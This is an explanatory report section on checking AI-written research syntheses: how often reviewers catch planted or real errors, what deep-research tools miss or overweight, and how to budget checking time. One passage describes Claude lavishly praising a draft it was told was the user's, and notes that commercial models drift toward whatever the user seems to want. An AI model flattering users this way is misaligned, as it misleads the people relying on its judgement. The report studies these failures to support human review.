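These papers report new experiments rather than synthesize existing research, but their reviewers also had to judge whether a fluent text matched the evidence behind it. Their instructions were to check each paper's claims against its code, experiment logs and raw output, and to look for eight kinds of integrity problem. These included results that contradict the logs, methods that differ from the code, and real papers cited for claims they don't make.

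The reviewers flagged integrity problems in 47 reviews (16.7%), covering 39 of the 140 papers. Many other reviews described such a problem without formally flagging it. When Tang and colleagues had a language model sort the reviewers' comments, it found at least one of the eight kinds of problem in 124 reviews (44%). Reviewers flagged an invented or misdescribed method in 20 of the 22 reviews that described one, but flagged a flawed experimental design in only 22 of 64. Part of that difference is intentional, because the instructions asked reviewers to separate deception from ordinary weaknesses.

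Tang and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that the most serious failures are "reliably caught". Reviewers flagged 20 of the 22 problems they noticed, but nobody knows how many invented methods went unnoticed.

Flags were also more common in reviews with low ratings. Reviewers flagged problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating, 0, and in 2.0% of those that gave a 6, the highest rating any paper received. Weak papers may well contain more fabrication, but the same person gave both the rating and the flag. A reviewer who found an invented result would naturally lower the rating, and one who liked a paper may have searched its logs less thoroughly.

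Reviewers of the same paper agreed on its overall quality about as well as referees at large AI conferences do. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, 28% received identical ratings, and another 47% received ratings at most one step apart on a six-step scale. Tang and colleagues don't report agreement on integrity problems, which matters more here, but the totals allow a rough estimate. Reviewers raised 47 flags on 39 papers, so at most eight papers were flagged by more than one reviewer. If papers with a single review were flagged at the average rate, about 31 of the 39 flagged papers had at least two reviews. For roughly three-quarters or more of those 31 papers, another reviewer had the same paper and files and raised no flag.

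In one such case, a paper on making language models handle long texts more efficiently received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and one reviewer flagged a problem in the underlying files. The team later checked the paper's facts, citations and consistency with the files, then posted it on a preprint server with the results unchanged. Either the concern was unfounded or minor, or the other reviewers and the team all missed a real problem.

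The reviewers' care evidently varied. Three of the 284 reviews submitted discussed the wrong paper. In three-quarters of the valid reviews, the reviewer disclosed using a language model, mostly for polishing and summarising. Two of the named reviewers are also among the system's authors, so the group was not fully independent. Still, this is a large set of reviews by people with relevant expertise, and it suggests that two reviewers may find different faults even when both have access to the evidence.

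### Planted errors in medical peer review

Reviewers also catch few of the errors in text written by people. Medical researchers were testing peer reviewers with planted errors well before language models could write a paper. The best-known experiment is by Schroter and colleagues (2008). *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes how they took three published trial reports, removed anything that identified the authors, and added nine major errors to each. They invited 607 reviewers to take part.

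*Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishing, reports that between 418 and 522 *BMJ* reviewers examined each paper, which contained major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 major errors, depending on the paper, or 29 to 33% of the total. Individual reviewers differed widely. For the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9, so a reviewer who found one major error and a reviewer who found four were both within one standard deviation of the average.

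Reviewers seem to do no better with naturally occurring errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

Journals have looked for ways to improve reviewing. In a 1998 trial, Godlee and colleagues asked some reviewers to sign their reports and hid the authors' names from others. According to the guide to reviewing trials, such efforts have had mixed results. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, found that training reviewers had no effect on the quality of their reports. A short course is therefore unlikely to turn an average reviewer of syntheses into a good one, though training in the narrower task of checking claims against the evidence might work better.

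The 29 to 33% catch rate comes from reviews of trial reports and can't be assumed to hold for syntheses. Referees of a trial report look for faults in the trial's conduct and reporting, which they can often see in the manuscript itself. Errors in a synthesis are harder to find because the reviewer usually has to open other documents. But the medical reviewers had a disadvantage too. They were judging a whole paper, and an error counted as found only if they noticed it without prompting and wrote it down. A reviewer who had already found three serious flaws had good reason to recommend rejection, and so had little reason to search for the other six.

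The specialists in Huang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had to judge selected sentences one by one, and random guessing would have caught half of the altered ones. This could explain much of the gap between their catch rate of at least 53% and the *BMJ* reviewers' 29 to 33%.

An expert who reads a draft synthesis from start to finish and marks whatever looks wrong works more like the *BMJ* reviewers. She would probably catch more errors if she had to record a verdict and a source for each claim in a numbered list, although none of these experiments compared the two methods on the same text.

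## Finding what the synthesis left out or overweighted

To find what a synthesis left out, a reviewer needs information from outside the draft, because checks on references, quotations and claims all start from something in it. Where she should look depends on how the gap arose.

The paragraph on school start times could have narrowed a reader's attention in three ways. The tool may have missed some of the studies of grades, perhaps because they sit behind a paywall. It found eight, but gave all the weight to the four that reported a gain. It also left out the question of how a later finish affects pupils with afternoon jobs, so nothing prompted it to search for those studies. A reviewer can test the search with a list of works that any good synthesis would cite, and test the weighting by sorting the citations by year, publisher, region and viewpoint. She has to search for people who disagree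 with the draft to find the questions it left out.

### Sources the search never found

In the test on the Spanish plume literature, Al Kalbani and colleagues knew all 102 articles that a complete search would return. Codex found 42, ChatGPT Deep Research 40, Gemini Deep Research 16, Claude Code 15, and the web version of Claude seven. Together the five tools found at least 57. The total may be higher because Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16.

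Access explains much of the shortfall. When Codex and Claude Code repeated the search after one of the researchers had signed in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions, Codex went from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Logging in also got the agents past websites that had blocked them as bots, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from the subscriptions themselves. Some free articles had been out of reach too. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. Codex wasn't blocked and found eight.

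The five tools were more likely to miss older articles and those in the journal *Weather*. They found 78% of the articles published from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. They found just 13 of the 35 articles in *Weather*, whose publisher offers many of the older ones only as scanned images that a text search can't read. Of the four articles in the collection specifically about the Spanish plume, the only one that no tool named appeared in *Weather* in 1998.

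Of the 102 articles, 84 mention the Spanish plume only in passing, and a review of the weather pattern could do without most of them. But the tools also did badly on the 18 that discuss it in any depth. No tool found more than 12 of those, and the worst found four.

A reader can't tell from the finished report what the synthesis left out, so the reviewer needs a list of essential works that doesn't depend on the tool. She should write it before she reads the draft, because the draft can limit what comes to mind. A list from memory will also have gaps, and she can fill some of them from an older review, a textbook, a librarian's search or a colleague in another country. Al Kalbani and colleagues also recommend searching publishers' websites directly, searching separately for older work, and checking the tool's search record for websites that blocked it.

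The choice of database also affects how much a search finds. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which covers full texts.

Suppose the reviewer lists 20 works and finds 12 of them in the synthesis, a coverage of 60%. With so short a list, the result depends heavily on which works she happened to choose, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. A short list can therefore reveal a poor search but can't establish that a search was thorough.

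### Estimating the size of a literature from two searches

Two searches can also give a rough estimate of how many works exist, including those that neither search found. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second.

Suppose one search finds n1 relevant works, another finds n2, and m works appear in both. The second search found a share m / n1 of the works that the first had found. If it was equally likely to find any other relevant work, it should have found about the same share of the whole literature, which is n2 / N, where N is the unknown total. Setting the two shares equal and rearranging gives:

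N = n1 × n2 / m

Codex found 42 articles on the Spanish plume and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. Al Kalbani and colleagues don't report how many articles both tools found, but it must have been at least 25, because the two lists total 82 and all five tools together found only 57 different articles. An overlap of 25 gives an estimate of 42 × 40 / 25, or about 67 articles, well below the true number of 102. A larger overlap would make the estimate even smaller, down to 42 if Codex found all 40 of ChatGPT's articles.

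The estimate is too low because the two searches tended to miss the same articles. Both tools ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and probably met many of the same barriers. The searches had at least 25 articles in common, while two independent searches of this size would have had about 16.

Suppose a literature has 100 works, of which 60 are free to read and 40 are behind a paywall that neither search can get past. Each search independently finds 30 of the free works, so about 15 appear in both. The estimated total is 30 × 30 / 15 = 60, which is the number of free works, and it would be the same however many works were behind the paywall.

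Even when every work is free to read, the estimate can also be too low because every search tends to find the best-known works, which increases the overlap. But if one search covers medical journals and the other covers education journals, they will share few works, and the estimate will be too high.

Logging in removed a barrier that both tools had faced. Codex and Claude Code, which used different models, then found 82 and 79 of the 102 existing articles. They must have found between 59 and 79 of the same articles, so the estimated total would have been between 82 and 110, much closer to the truth.

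A reviewer can use her must-have list as one of the two searches. If she listed 20 works, and the synthesis cites 60 relevant works including 12 of hers, the estimated total is 20 × 60 / 12 = 100 relevant works, of which the synthesis missed 40. Chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 75 to 165. The works an expert thinks of are likely to be ones a tool finds easily, which pushes the estimate down. She can treat a high estimate as a sign that much is missing, unless the two searches covered different parts of the literature, but she can't rely on a low one to show that little is missing.

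### Sources found but given the wrong weight

Three of the tools worked from PDFs of the articles, so access to the text did not limit them. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked them whether each article discussed the Spanish plume substantially or only mentioned it in passing. All three correctly classified the 18 substantial articles. But Codex also classified 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. Someone who relied on Claude Code, the most accurate of the three, would have believed that 52 articles discussed the plume in depth.

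The tools also had trouble with finer details. The benchmark review's database lists seven articles that describe a prefrontal trough, a band of low pressure ahead of a cold front. NotebookLM found six of them but also attributed one to 33 other articles. Codex found only one of the seven, but had no false positives.

Such mistakes could make a literature look more united than it is. If 40 articles repeat an assumption in their introductions and two test it, a tool that treats all 42 as evidence will report strong support. Al Kalbani and colleagues didn't test whether such mistakes explain why all three syntheses overstated agreement. They had told the tools to give analytical studies more weight than passing mentions, and to finish with a table that included any contradicting sources for each theme. The benchmark review's lead author still noticed that all three tools used unusually confident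 language when describing areas of agreement.

Profiling the citations can reveal some of these problems. The reviewer lists the references in a spreadsheet and records each work's year, publisher, region studied and position, and whether it investigates the question or only mentions it. She can profile the three syntheses this way using Al Kalbani and colleagues' data.

| | Articles cited | Substantial articles | Passing mentions | Median year |
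|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79 | 18 | 61 | 2017 |
| NotebookLM | 41 | 16 | 25 | 2016 |
| Codex | 27 | 13 | 14 | 2012 |
| Whole collection | 102 | 18 | 84 | 2015 |

Claude Code covered every substantial article, but only by citing most of the collection. Codex was more selective and missed five substantial articles, four of them published since 2020. Its synthesis therefore favoured older work, although the web searches had favoured recent work. A reviewer who knows that AI searches tend to miss old articles could easily have checked for missing older work and overlooked the missing recent articles.

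A profile is informative only in comparison with the field. Articles from 2020 onwards make up 37% of those the five searches found but 26% of the collection, an overrepresentation that the 37% alone would not reveal. Reviewers rarely have a complete collection to compare with, but a database can show how many papers on the topic appeared each year and in which journals. That comparison will be unreliable if the database has the same gaps as the tool.

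It may take a specialist to notice regional gaps in a synthesis. In *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) had OpenAI's and Google's deep research tools write surveys of language-technology research in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya, then compared them with published surveys. Both tools did poorly at picking out the most valuable work, and Google's had the larger regional gaps. The tools relied mostly on existing surveys and summaries, while an ordinary Google search turned up newer work on a wider range of subjects. This was a small test of tools from early 2025. The researchers rated the results themselves, and Tonja had led the Ethiopian survey used as one of the standards. But some of their questions are still useful, such as whether the coverage of each language matches the amount of research on it and whether the report includes new resources that few people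 know about.

Viewpoint is harder to profile because experts disagree about which works matter. Lahlou and colleagues asked two researchers to rate the relevance of all 280 papers on food systems. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.17 between one researcher and Claude, and about zero between the other researcher and ChatGPT. The researchers then agreed on the 31 most relevant papers, and Claude chose 31 of its own. The two selections shared six papers, while two random selections would have shared between three and four on average.

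Claude wrote a mainstream review from its own selection of papers and a critical review from the researchers' selection, and neither was balanced. The mainstream review followed the Multi-Level Perspective, the field's dominant theory, in which innovations develop in protected niches before they change the wider system. It treated other work as additions to that theory. The critical review listed criticisms of the theory but never explained it. Lahlou and colleagues suggest that Claude gave each idea space according to how many of the papers discussed it, rather than how important it was. An expert who compares a draft with her own preferred papers may therefore correct one imbalance but introduce another.

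The model also left out 11 of the 31 papers it was given for the critical review, and one of the researchers spent eight hours identifying the gaps and working the missing papers in. A reviewer who supplied the sources herself can find such omissions in minutes by comparing her list with the draft's references.

A citation count can't show whether a synthesis has used a paper for its main point. The critical review cited a Dutch study of farmers who protect nature on their land, and correctly reported that nature protection brought in less than 10% of income for 81% of farms. The review used these figures to question whether markets can make farming sustainable, whereas the study had used them to show that subsidies were essential. The review also left out the study's main contribution, a way of combining three theories.

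### Questions and positions that nobody raised

A synthesis can cite a good spread of sources and still leave out an important position. Saadi Lahlou, who led the food-systems study, tested this with a theory called "arenas of development", which explains change through conflict and negotiation between the groups involved. He thought it fitted his team's field data well, but it was outside the mainstream. He didn't mention it to his colleagues, to see whether a literature review that started from the mainstream would lead them to it. They and their AI tools collected 280 papers and produced two drafts, and the theory never came up.

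This was one theory in one project, and people as well as models had failed to mention it. But any expert can easily repeat the test. Before she asks for a synthesis, she writes down one or two positions a good synthesis should include and keeps them out of the prompt. If they don't appear, other positions she doesn't know about may be missing too.

Al Kalbani and colleagues' study is less informative about questions the syntheses missed, because the researchers supplied the questions. They asked for ten themes, four of which reflected problems the published review had already identified. Even so, the review's lead author noted that none of the three syntheses recognised that Spain lies on the path of air from Africa, which is central to the debate about where the plume originates.

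The tools did better when the prompt asked for research gaps. Codex, like the published review, proposed studying plumes that produce no storms. This is a good proposal because reports of storms can't show how often a plume passes without one. NotebookLM only repeated gaps already stated in the articles.

To find missing positions, the reviewer can take each main conclusion and search for the strongest work against it. For school start times, she might combine the topic with "no effect", "criticism" or "unintended consequences", and then check which later papers citing the best-known study dispute it. She should also consider who else might study the question. Labour economists may have written about pupils' jobs, and transport researchers about school buses, without using the phrase "school start times". A colleague who rejects the draft's conclusion could probably name the important objections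 in a few minutes.

Claims about gaps in the research deserve a separate search, because "little is known about" may mean only that the tool found little. For example, the mainstream food-systems review recommended more research on power, culture and the experience of poorer countries, but according to Lahlou and colleagues, the critical review showed that researchers had already explored much of this.

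A reviewer can also ask the tool for objections. When Lahlou asked Claude to compare its draft with his edited version, Claude wrote that its own text ignored colonial history and treated political conflicts as technical problems. His team agreed with much of this analysis. But Lahlou had told Claude that the other version was his, and Claude's answer praised it lavishly. The researchers warn that commercial models tend to go further in whatever direction the user seems to want. Asking for criticism may therefore produce objections the reviewer already accepts, while a literature search can turn up ones she hadn't expected.

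### Is AI narrowing science as a whole?

If many researchers rely on syntheses with the same bias, whole fields could end up reading and studying the same things. Large studies of published papers seem to have conflicting results on whether AI is having this effect.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* in 2026, provides the best-known evidence of narrowing. The researchers analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, and used a classifier on titles and abstracts to identify 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI methods. They then represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together, and measured how widely samples of papers were spread. The AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than the others. Papers that cited the same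 AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which Hao and colleagues interpret as a sign that many researchers are working on the same popular problems with little contact. They also found that AI research concentrates on topics with plenty of data.

Their headline result compares two groups of papers, so it doesn't mean that science has shrunk by 4.63%. Most of the AI in the study also differs considerably from a deep research tool. Common methods included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which researchers use to analyse data. A biologist who sorted cell images with a neural network would count as an AI user, but one who asked a chatbot to write her literature review probably wouldn't, because her paper's title and abstract wouldn't mention it. The study includes papers published since ChatGPT's release,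 but Hao and colleagues call that part of the analysis preliminary.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found signs that researchers cite more broadly after they start writing with language models. They used the wording of abstracts from 2.1 million preprints, posted between January 2018 and June 2024, to estimate when each author began using a model. They then compared how the references of adopters and non-users changed. Adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books, although the increase wasn't statistically significant in one of the three archives. The works they cited were on average about 0.4 years newer and had slightly fewer citations.

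Kusumegi and colleagues also examined 246 million views and downloads on the preprint server arXiv. In February 2023, Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Visitors from Bing then opened books at a 26.3% higher rate, relative to visitors from Google, and opened newer and less-cited papers.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show language models caused these changes, and their data end before deep research tools appeared. Their measures are also imperfect indicators of breadth. A shift towards younger references may mean that older work gets less attention, as it did in the searches for Spanish plume articles. The average citation count of references could also fall if every adopter moved to the same few little-known papers.

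The two sets of results are compatible. Hao and colleagues measured which topics researchers study when they use AI methods, while Kusumegi and colleagues measured which works researchers read and cite when they write or search with language models. A field could easily study fewer topics while citing a wider range of work. The results conflict only when people summarise them as "AI narrows science" and "AI broadens science".

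More recent studies support both sides. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers 46 fields from 1960 to 2024, also finds that AI-based research concentrates on fewer topics. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tracks 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine, and finds that individual careers have instead broadened. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16% more than the earlier trend predicted. References to work outside a paper's own field also rose above the trend. But the scientists whose prose showed the strongest signs of AI were already working across more fields before 2023, so the difference may partly reflect which scientists adopt these tools.

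Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found little change of either kind. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics stayed almost constant in physics and mathematics. It narrowed in computer science, but had begun to do so years before ChatGPT. In the health and life sciences it appeared to narrow sharply after 2022, mainly because journals had adopted standard passages on licensing and authors' contributions, which made papers look more alike. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, most of the apparent narrowing disappeared.

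The evidence that AI has narrowed science as a whole is therefore weak so far. But none of these studies covered AI-written syntheses, and a reviewer can't use an average across millions of papers to judge whether the draft in front of her is narrow.

### How many omissions experts notice

Neither the Spanish plume study nor the food-systems study measured how often experts notice omissions. Al Kalbani and colleagues knew which substantial articles each of the three syntheses had left out, but they didn't count how many of those omissions the two experts noticed. Lahlou and colleagues found the eleven missing papers by comparing the draft with their own list, and they didn't test whether a reader would notice the gaps.

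The experts' ratings of the Spanish plume syntheses offer a hint, because one criterion was depth and breadth. The benchmark review's lead author gave Claude Code 4.3 out of 5, NotebookLM 3.3 and Codex 3.0, the same order as the number of substantial articles each covered (18, 16 and 13). The other expert, who studies storms, gave them 2.9, 2.6 and 2.9, so she rated the synthesis that left out five of the 18 substantial articles as highly as the one that left out none.

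This evidence is weak, because Claude Code's synthesis was about twice as long as the others, which may have raised the lead author's score, and because nobody had asked either expert to list missing articles. But it fits the idea that a reviewer has to know the particular literature, not just the subject, to notice gaps. The lead author had spent a whole project assembling these 102 articles, which few reviewers of a synthesis will have done.

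O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed 57 studies of software that drafts or transcribes clinical notes, including systems that listen to a consultation and write it up. They report that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to spot, because a clinician has to notice that something is missing. Omissions were also more common than hallucinations. The reported rates suggest that 3.45% of the sentences in a transcript were left out of the note, while 1.47% of the sentences in the note were hallucinations. But hallucinations were more often serious, as 44% of them could cause major harm, compared with 16.7% of omissions.

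A clinician can check a note against her memory of the appointment, or against a transcript if the system keeps one. The reviewer of a synthesis has no comparable record of what it should include. AI reviewers can't be relied on to find omissions, since they too have missed ones that researchers planted.

Researchers could use the Spanish plume material to measure directly how often experts notice omissions. Al Kalbani and colleagues have published the tools' outputs and know which substantial articles each synthesis omitted. A new group of storm experts could read Codex's synthesis and list what was missing, and researchers could then count how many of the five articles each expert named.

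## Deciding how much to check in the time available

The checks described so far are looking up each reference, opening the source behind each claim and searching for work the draft left out. Few reviewers have time to do all of this. How much they can safely skip depends on how many errors the draft contains, which they don't know when they start.

### What a full check costs

Huang and colleagues needed over 400 expert-hours to build their set of 944 checked claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, a report with 200 claims would take about 85 hours, more than two working weeks.

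That rate is probably too high for an ordinary review. The 400 hours include three later rounds in which the experts reconsidered claims that AI checkers had disputed. On the test set, the experts spent 65.5% of their time on the first round, when they worked alone. If the same share holds for all 944 claims, a first check took about 17 minutes per claim, or 55 hours for 200 claims. The researchers had also picked out central and doubtful claims, which should take longer to check than the average sentence, and asked for a written justification each time. However, the experts knew their subjects well, and their first checks were only 60.8% accurate on the hidden claims, so a more reliable check might take longer.

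At the other extreme, Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, estimates that a simple source check takes about two minutes. Claude had told him that a paper he had co-written proved poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops and didn't look at memory. At two minutes each, 200 claims would take less than seven hours to check. However, the estimate covers only finding the source and seeing whether it contains the claim. A statement that rests on several papers, or on none, takes far longer.

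The number of claims is a rough guide to how long checking will take. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out that a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess.

Review time limits how much work a tool can save. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, illustrates this with GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to test its models. OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. According to the GDPval paper, GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert has reviewed the output and redone whatever fails. Lijo calculates that even if every output had been perfect, review time would have capped the gain at 3.6 times. GPT-5 dates from 2025, but a better model would raise that cap only if people also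 spent less time on review.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose a draft of 200 claims contains six bad ones, and the reviewer has time to check 40, picked at random. The chance that her first pick is sound is 194/200, the chance that the next is also sound is 193/199, and so on. Multiplying the 40 fractions gives a 26% chance that she never sees a bad claim. If she recognises only 60% of the bad claims she checks, the chance that she reports none rises to 46%.

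The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, with the time each would take at 25 minutes a claim.

| Claims in the sample | Hours | Chance of examining no bad claim | Chance of reporting none (60% catch rate) | Bad claims caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 53% | 69% | 0.4 |
| 40 | 17 | 26% | 46% | 0.7 |
| 80 | 34 | 4% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 120 | 51 | 0.4% | 7% | 2.2 |
| 200 | 85 | 0% | 0.4% | 3.6 |

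Finding no errors in a sample of 40 claims is weak evidence that a draft is good. A reviewer who never missed an error could conclude, with 95% confidence, that the draft has fewer than 13 bad claims. If she caught only 60% of errors, she could conclude only that it has fewer than 23, or at most about one claim in nine.

Random samples are much better at exposing poor drafts. If 20 of the 200 claims were bad, a sample of 40 would miss all of them less than 1% of the time, and a reviewer who catches 60% of the bad claims they check would report none only 7% of the time. About two working days of random checking can therefore be enough to reject a draft, but it does little to repair one because most of the bad claims are outside the sample.

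### Choosing claims by importance and risk

A reviewer who wants to correct the draft should start with the claims that would do the most damage if wrong and those most likely to be wrong. She can judge importance by asking which claims the conclusion depends on. If a policy brief recommends later school start times because of a gain in grades, the size of that gain matters more than the year a district first tried the idea.

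Hirsch and colleagues found that deep research tools went wrong far more often when merging sources than when condensing a single document, so a sentence that draws on several papers deserves more suspicion than one that reports a single result. People who work with evidence seem to be similarly cautious. For *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence*, Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen (2026) interviewed 13 people involved in animal research and its oversight, who valued AI for finding studies and extracting details but were warier of its interpretations and judgements of quality.

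Suppose the reviewer sorts the 200 claims by risk, and the riskiest 60 include five of the six bad ones. If she checks 40 of those 60, on average she will examine about three bad claims and catch two, compared with 0.7 caught in a random sample of 40. This gain depends on how well she sorted the claims. Some bad claims look low-risk, such as the invented trial result that matched what specialists already believed about HIV-prevention drugs. If all six were like that, she might find none.

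She also can't use the error rate in a targeted sample to estimate the rate in the whole draft. In Huang and colleagues' test set, 27% of the claims that the researchers hadn't deliberately made wrong were unsupported. The rate for the full reports was probably lower, since they had looked for doubtful claims. Likewise, if she checks the ten most important claims and finds them sound, she can vouch for those ten, as far as her catch rate allows, but not for the other 190. That may be enough for a decision that depends only on those ten.

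Some reviewers will want to do both, for example by checking 30 risky claims and ten random ones from the rest. This is sensible as long as nobody concludes much from the ten, because even if all ten are sound, the error rate in the remaining claims could still be as high as about a quarter.

Huang and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if their experts had reconsidered only some of the claims that AI checkers disputed. With a random quarter of the disputes in each round, accuracy on the hidden claims would have reached 76.2% after three rounds. It would have reached 85.3% with half and 89.5% with three-quarters, compared with 90.9% for all of them, so the last quarter added only 1.4 percentage points. This doesn't mean that a reviewer can skip a quarter of an ordinary draft, because the checkers had already narrowed the search to disputed claims.

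### When another minute of checking stops paying

Lijo treats deciding how long to check as a search problem. A draft has a probability q of containing one serious error. If the error is there, the reviewer needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it, and her chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). An error she finds takes R minutes to fix. One she misses takes up c minutes of somebody's time later.

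Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of later work on average. The best checking time is therefore

V = κ × ln(q / q0), where q0 = κ / (c − R)

If the error rate q is at or below the threshold q0, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time, so it is better to skip the review.

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to deal with if missed, so q0 is 5/590, or 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each one for about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of errors. If only 1% do, she should spend 50 seconds on each, which catches 15%. In both cases, 0.85% of the drafts she passes on will still contain an error. In this model, a better drafting tool therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the final work more accurate until its drafts need no review.

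Trust matters in the model because the reviewer decides how long to check based on the error rate she believes in. Suppose the true rate is 10%, but she thinks it is 1%. She spends 50 seconds on each draft, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. She appears to save about 12 minutes a draft, but the total time, including dealing with the extra errors, is 33.5 minutes longer than if she had known the true rate. Overestimating the rate tenfold would waste only seven minutes. A reviewer who doesn't know how good a tool is should therefore assume that it is worse than it looks.

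She can justify skipping review only with a record of audits. If the true error rate is q, the chance that k drafts in a row are clean is (1 − q)^k. When q equals the threshold q0, that chance falls to 5% after about 3/q0 drafts, or 352 in this example. The drafts must all be the same kind of task, and the auditor must find every error. An auditor who caught 60% of errors would need nearly 590 clean audits. At one draft per working day, auditing 352 would take well over a year, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the model.

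The model allows for at most one serious error per draft, so it doesn't suit a long synthesis. If each claim independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, 87% of reports with 200 claims would contain at least one error. Skipping the review of a whole synthesis could be worthwhile only if most of its errors were easy to correct later.

The same reasoning applies to omissions, though Lijo doesn't extend it to them. Suppose it takes an hour of searching, on average, to find an important study that the draft left out, and the other figures stay the same. The search is then worthwhile if the chance of such an omission is above 60/590, or about 10%. In the test on the Spanish plume, every tool missed at least 6 of the 18 substantial articles, and at that rate the search would easily be worth the time.

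Making claims quicker to check lowers q0, so fewer errors get through. Lijo therefore predicts that sources and other aids to checking will improve the final work, while more accurate models will mainly save time. One way to test this would be to give reviewers a synthesis that links each claim to a source passage.

Lijo tested part of the model in an experiment with an AI system as the reviewer, so the results aren't direct evidence of how people behave. The AI reviewer checked short briefs, each with nine figures, that another AI system had drafted from company filings. When its instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, but it switched abruptly between checking and not checking instead of changing gradually as the model predicts. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures than it did with the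 true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none.

Lijo cites one suggestive result in people, from a study in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that the AI model handled badly. Consultants who used the model were faster than those who worked without it, but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have checked little because a mistake in an experiment had no consequences for them. Lijo accepts that the published data can't distinguish these explanations.

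The exact formulas depend on how quickly we assume people find errors. Under other assumptions, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, but too much trust still never makes the result more accurate.

### Rare errors may be easier to miss

In Lijo's model, the reviewer chooses to look less hard when errors are rare. Even people who are trying to find every error may miss a larger share of them when there are few to find. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* and know it mainly from visual tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Searchers who seldom find anything tend to give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

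If the effect applies to checking claims, the catch rates from the experiments overstate the share of errors reviewers would catch in a good draft. About 41% of the claims in Huang and colleagues' test set were wrong or unsupported, including those the researchers had altered, so the experts met a bad claim every two or three sentences. The *BMJ* reviewers had nine major errors to find in each paper. In a draft with six bad claims out of 200, a reviewer could easily check 30 in a row without finding anything wrong, and be much less alert by the time she reached a bad one. Neither experiment tested whether the catch rate changes with the number of errors.

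Reading a paper to check a claim also differs from glancing at an X-ray. A reviewer who has to record a verdict and a source for every claim can't stop looking early, which may protect her from part of the effect. Planting a few known errors in the draft would make errors less rare and show how many she misses.

### Whether people do the checks

These calculations assume the reviewer is willing to check. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a system that helps researchers write systematic literature reviews and stops at mandatory checkpoints until a researcher makes a decision. After a short time using it, 22 (35%) of 63 postgraduate students, researchers and people from industry said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. They were reporting an attitude, and might be more careful with a review under their own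 name. But a researcher with that attitude can approve a draft at every checkpoint without reading it.

Other surveys seem more encouraging. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verification.

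People can give these answers and still check poorly. "Some of the time" may mean rarely, and people count weak checks as checking. One of the students treated agreement between different AI tools as a form of verification, although the tools can make the same mistake. Another at first accepted a wrong answer on tax law, and concluded that you have to understand a field to judge what AI says about it.

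The effort of checking also puts people off. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (Du, 2026), a survey of 432 students, found that those who thought checking took more effort were less motivated to do it. The survey measured intentions at one point in time, so it can't establish cause.

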